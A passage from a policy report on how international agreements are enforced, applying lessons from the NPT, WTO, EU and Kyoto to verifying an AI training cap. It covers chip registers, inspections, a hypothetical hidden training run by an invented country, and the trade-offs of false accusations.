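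Governments had tried to get round the veto in the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. Any participant could bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. This form of automatic suspension worked in part. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But an automatic penalty still needs someone to carry it out and check it. Russia and China did not recognise the sanctions, and on 17 September 2026 both vetoed an American proposal to extend UN monitoring of them, which had 11 votes in favour (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*).

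Iran says it remains committed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026) reports that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the Bushehr power station in November but still cannot enter the enrichment plants. In the same article, former Iranian negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian says Iran fears the agency's findings would help the United States and Israel choose targets. Pressure to leave the treaty is growing. Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) reports that the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity".

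Military strikes heavily damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that had tracked its uranium. A government that bombed a rival's data centre might likewise lose the ability to monitor what the rival did next.

Most of the NPT's parties have never tried to build nuclear weapons, many because they had no wish to or relied on an ally for protection. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium, and made clear that their alliance was at stake. South Korea cancelled the purchase. The alliance probably mattered more than the treaty, which did not forbid such a plant.

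### Withdrawal as a form of defection

A state that leaves an agreement with proper notice breaks no rule, but it is still defecting if it leaves to do what the agreement forbids or to escape a penalty. Canada and North Korea both left agreements for such reasons. The table shows how easy it is to leave different agreements.

| Agreement | Notice required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Two years, unless both sides agree otherwise | United Kingdom (2020) |
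| Montreal Protocol | One year | Nobody |
| WTO | Six months | Nobody in its first 30 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | One year | Canada (2012) |
| Paris Agreement | One year | United States (2020 and 2026) |
| ABM Treaty | Six months | United States (2002) |
| NPT | Three months | North Korea (2003) |

States have stayed in the two worldwide agreements that give members better trading terms than outsiders, even though they could leave either within a year. The sample is small, and the Montreal Protocol was also inexpensive to comply with, but this suggests that what a state loses by leaving matters more than how much notice it must give. Drafters can increase that loss by requiring a departing state to return equipment or answer for earlier breaches. The Security Council declared in 2009 that a state leaving the NPT remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. But harsher terms for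 leaving may discourage governments from joining.

### What other treaties use instead

| EU advantage | Closest replacement elsewhere | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court with compulsory jurisdiction | WTO panels and Appellate Body | One member could stop appeals |
| National courts | Canada's 2007 Kyoto law | Parliament repealed it |
| Funds to withhold | Montreal's Multilateral Fund | Little hold over rich states |
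| Costly market to leave | Trade limits with non-parties | Members must control the supply or the market |
| Dealings on many subjects | Bargains across treaties | Depend on the politics of the moment |

Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol was a bargain of this last kind. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry to the WTO, President Vladimir Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification, and Russia ratified that November. Trade limits last longer because members apply them every day, but powerful states can still make exceptions. In 1992 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to supply only the five recognised nuclear powers and countries that accept full inspections. In 2008 the United States persuaded them to exempt India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

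Late laws, missing staff and slow investigations would probably also hamper an AI agreement, since they hamper the EU despite its strong courts. The EU's experience with fines and withheld funds applies only if the agreement gives its members something they would hate to lose, and access to advanced chips is the obvious candidate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping dangerous training runs by controlling who can obtain and use computing power, and cites the NPT and its inspectors as a model. Its proposed limits on chip sales more closely resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, and like them would work best on countries that depend on foreign suppliers.

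It is harder to establish a court that can rule against the largest members. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against the United States for more than two decades, until Washington blocked the appointment of new judges.

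## How a breach of an AI agreement would be found and answered

The WTO's judges ruled on tariffs that the United States had announced, so nobody had to discover the breach. A hidden AI training run would be much harder to deal with, because it would have no immediate victim to complain, and the other parties could not fairly punish a breach that nobody had proved.

Some promises leave inspectors almost nothing to check. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A cap on training is easier to check because a large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

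### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two parts. Inspectors must check that a country's reports of its computing are accurate, for example that a model came from the training run described. They must also check that the country has left no computing out of its reports, whether at known data centres or hidden ones.

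Inspectors can check a known data centre by accounting for its chips' time. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 560,000 chip-hours at half the chips' top speed. If the operator can prove what the chips did for 7 million of those chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 are too few for such a run that month.

A government may refuse inspections. Baker and colleagues point out that other states could then presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. The EU's Court is stricter about proof and requires the Commission to show that a state has broken the law without relying on presumptions, although the state has a duty to cooperate.

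### Checks that could start now

Governments could begin with a register of chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted detailed rules for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under their draft, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites. Each country would list the chips' type, number and location, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

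Inspectors could then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this needs no new technology, only permission to enter. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. The IAEA already monitors nuclear material this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

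People who work on a forbidden project could also report it. The MIRI draft would cancel any secrecy contract that stopped them, and would require the parties to offer them and their families asylum. Inspectors could interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the best models. Baker and colleagues think such methods need little preparation, but that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

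Intelligence agencies would look for violations whether or not an agreement required it. Satellite images can show a large data centre under construction, and electricity records can show how much power it uses, but neither reveals what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six main methods, which the table lists.

| Method | What it would provide | Readiness |
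|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A record of what the chip has done | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against a determined state |
| Network taps | A check on the data that chips exchange | Needs research and new devices |
| Sensors, such as power meters | A check that reported work adds up | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon |
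| Interviews | Evidence of inconsistent accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Leads on hidden sites | Already exists |

### Checks that need years of work

With hardware-based attestation, a chip issues a signed statement about its location or its work, which others can verify. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that answers signals from servers around the world, so that the delay in its replies shows roughly where it is. Attestation would let inspectors visit less often, but chips would first need better protection against tampering.

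Another method is to rerun part of a reported training job and compare the results. This would require a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the company's code, and no such centre exists. A simpler method is for inspectors to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model together than to answer users' questions, so a data centre with limited connections could run existing models but not train large new ones. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment.

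Manufacturing would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of the finished security devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Testing three in a thousand would raise that to 95 per cent.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research. Two years later, Chinese and Western researchers wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that the field still has much to test. Governments can start this work without a treaty. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the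 ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

### What the texts provide for after a breach

The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on each party to report what it has done to carry out the treaty, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The Conference of the Parties can help settle disputes, which the parties must otherwise resolve by negotiation or other peaceful means. The Conference cannot send inspectors to a data centre or impose a penalty, and a party can leave with about three months' notice. These tools are reasonable for dealing with a government that has misunderstood a human rights obligation, but they would do little to deter one that was hiding a training run.

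The MIRI draft is much tougher. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some models had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A country that discovered an illegal run on its territory would have to report and stop it. Anyone who trained beyond the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so a government could not excuse a breach by saying it had misread the rules.

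A party that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search anyone who left in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, so that parties do not take "protective actions" unnecessarily. For a confirmed violation, Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then let countries escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

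However, the United States and China would both have to agree to every challenge inspection, so either could block one on its own territory, much as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action against themselves. To compensate, the draft would let each country do its own verification and see all the information that the treaty's technical body collects. That may be enough to detect a breach, but each would then have to decide alone how to respond.

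Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Although this procedure is easy to use, no state requested an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared a false alarm or retaliation in kind.

Al Ramiah and colleagues focus mainly on preventing breaches. They compare this to a payroll tax, which the employer deducts before the worker is paid. Chips would need a licence to operate, and large clusters could shut down automatically if they passed a limit. If a breach still occurred, regulators would seize the chips or fine the data centre, much as a tax office collects unpaid tax. This would work against a company whose government supports the rules, but if the government had ordered the breach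 itself, its regulators would be unlikely to seize anything.

Hardware guarantees could deal with that problem, because a chip that blocks forbidden work does so whoever owns it. In one version of Aarne and Petrie's proposal, chips would enforce rules that the parties could update. Updates would need the consent of designated approvers and would eventually expire, leaving basic rules in place. The proposal still relies on retaliation against countries that tamper with the chips or stockpile chips that lack the guarantees.

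The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can limit AI development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Their view resembles Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma and, like it, holds only for governments that see the incentives in the same way.

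### A hidden training run under an EU-style procedure

Suppose an invented country, Northland, has joined an agreement that caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations and requires it to register its data centres. Northland secretly starts a run of 10²⁵ operations on 4,000 H100s at an unregistered site. At half their top speed, the chips pass the cap on day 6 and finish on day 58. On day 10 an engineer contacts the agreement's inspectorate.

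An inspectorate that copied the European Commission would write to Northland and ask for an explanation. Northland would usually have two months to reply, and the model would be finished before then. The timings in the table are instead based on the inspectorate and its court moving as fast as the EU did over Poland's Supreme Court judges in 2018, when an interim order came 109 days after the first letter.

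| Day | Event | Who can block or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The engineer reports the run | |
| 12 | The inspectorate sends its first letter | Its leaders, if they need Northland's support on other matters |
| 43 | Northland's reply is due | Northland, by denying everything |
| 58 | The run ends | |
| 104 | The inspectorate sues | Its leaders again |
| 121 | The court orders a halt | Northland, by ignoring the order |

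The order arrives nine weeks too late. At the Commission's average pace in 2023, the case would take more than three years just to reach the court. The first letter would also warn Northland long before anybody visited the site, and the infringement procedure gives the Commission no general power to search sites. These drawbacks matter little when the evidence is a published law, but they could defeat enforcement here.

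The procedure protects Northland well if it is innocent, because it can explain itself twice before a trial and independent judges decide the case. Any faster procedure has to replace some of that protection.

### The same run with automatic suspension

Suppose now that the agreement has a standing panel of technical experts, none of whom may judge their own country. The panel decides only whether somebody trained a model above the cap at an undeclared site. It does not consider Northland's motives or recommend a penalty. If it finds a breach, Northland loses stated benefits three days later unless three-quarters of the parties vote to stop the suspension.

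| Day | Event | Who can block or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The engineer reports the run, and analysts find gaps in the chip register | |
| 12 | The panel orders an inspection | Governments that have refused to appoint panel members |
| 13 | Inspectors reach the site | Northland, but a refusal counts as a breach |
| 20 | The panel publishes its finding | |
| 23 | The suspension starts | Three-quarters of the parties, by voting to stop it |
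| After 23 | Suppliers cut Northland off | Any supplier that ignores the suspension |

A response on day 23 deters cheating much more strongly than one after 3.3 years. In the enforcement model from earlier in the report, with *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, a response after 3.3 years deters cheating only if the gain, *T*, is below about 7.8 a year. A response after 23 days deters it as long as *T* is below about 300 a year.

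That result depends on the suspension ending Northland's advantage, and it might not. By day 23 the run has used almost four times the permitted computing. Northland still has its 4,000 chips and could finish the model in the next five weeks. The site's chips could stop the run directly by blocking the work, but only if they had the guarantee built in.

The benefits must also matter to Northland. If it makes its own chips, it would need to risk losing something other than chip deliveries, perhaps trade. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) suggests that the United States threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual deal on the pace of AI. The parties could write a similar threat into the agreement as a penalty for either side.

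Some of the weak points have partial remedies. Panel members could stay in office until replaced, so that no government could empty the panel as the United States did the WTO's Appellate Body. Supplier countries could pass the necessary export rules in advance, to take effect if the panel finds a breach. Their leaders could still repeal those rules in a crisis, but they would have to do so openly.

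Northland also needs a reason to stop after the suspension begins. The parties could restore some benefits when Northland halted the run, more when it let inspectors supervise the deletion of the model, and the rest when it registered the chips. Italy's landfill fine similarly fell with each site that Italy cleaned up. Inspectors could never be sure that Northland had kept no copy of the model, so the parties might withhold some benefits for years.

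### The cost of a false accusation

Real breaches would probably be rare, so even a fairly accurate check would accuse many innocent countries. Suppose 200 sites a year look suspicious and two of them hide illegal runs. Suppose also that each type of check catches 90 per cent of illegal runs but wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. The table shows the results for an average year if the panel needs one, two or three positive checks before it rules that there was a breach.

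| Positive checks required | Illegal runs found | Innocent sites accused | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| Two | 1.6 | 0.5 | 77% |
| Three | 1.5 | 0.02 | 98% |

Requiring more checks prevents nearly all false accusations, but more real runs go undetected. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. Baker and colleagues describe their six methods as largely independent, but two intelligence agencies that rely on the same informant provide only one check.

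How much proof the panel should need depends on what happens next. Suppose that acting against an innocent country does damage *C*, that acting against a guilty one prevents harm *H*, and that the probability of guilt is *p*. Acting is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

p > C / (C + H)

If catching a real run does 20 times as much good as a wrongful inspection does harm, inspectors should go in once the probability of guilt exceeds about 5 per cent. If a wrongful suspension does as much harm as catching a real run does good, the probability should exceed 50 per cent before a suspension. In the example, one positive check would justify an inspection, and two would justify a suspension. If an agreement used the same standard of proof for both, inspections would come too late or suspensions too readily.

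A wrong accusation can damage relations for years. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stranded at sea for about three weeks before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals. Washington refused to apologise, and Chinese officials and commentators still cite the affair as a reason to distrust American intelligence. A country might leave an AI agreement if a similar mistake halted its chip imports.

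An inspection can also expose an innocent company's secrets. Under the MIRI draft, both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year would prevent a rival from using constant inspections to harass a country.

To limit the harm from errors, the parties could pay into a fund that compensates a wrongly suspended country. A suspension could also lapse after 90 days unless a second panel confirmed the finding. Northland would then have some reason to wait out the 90 days, so the period should pause while a country refuses to admit inspectors.

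Mistakes would be most dangerous if the devices that monitored chips could also switch them off, because a false reading could then shut down hospitals' and banks' computing along with a suspected training run. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. But if the accused country or a close ally were among them, it could block the shutdown of a training run that did breach the agreement.
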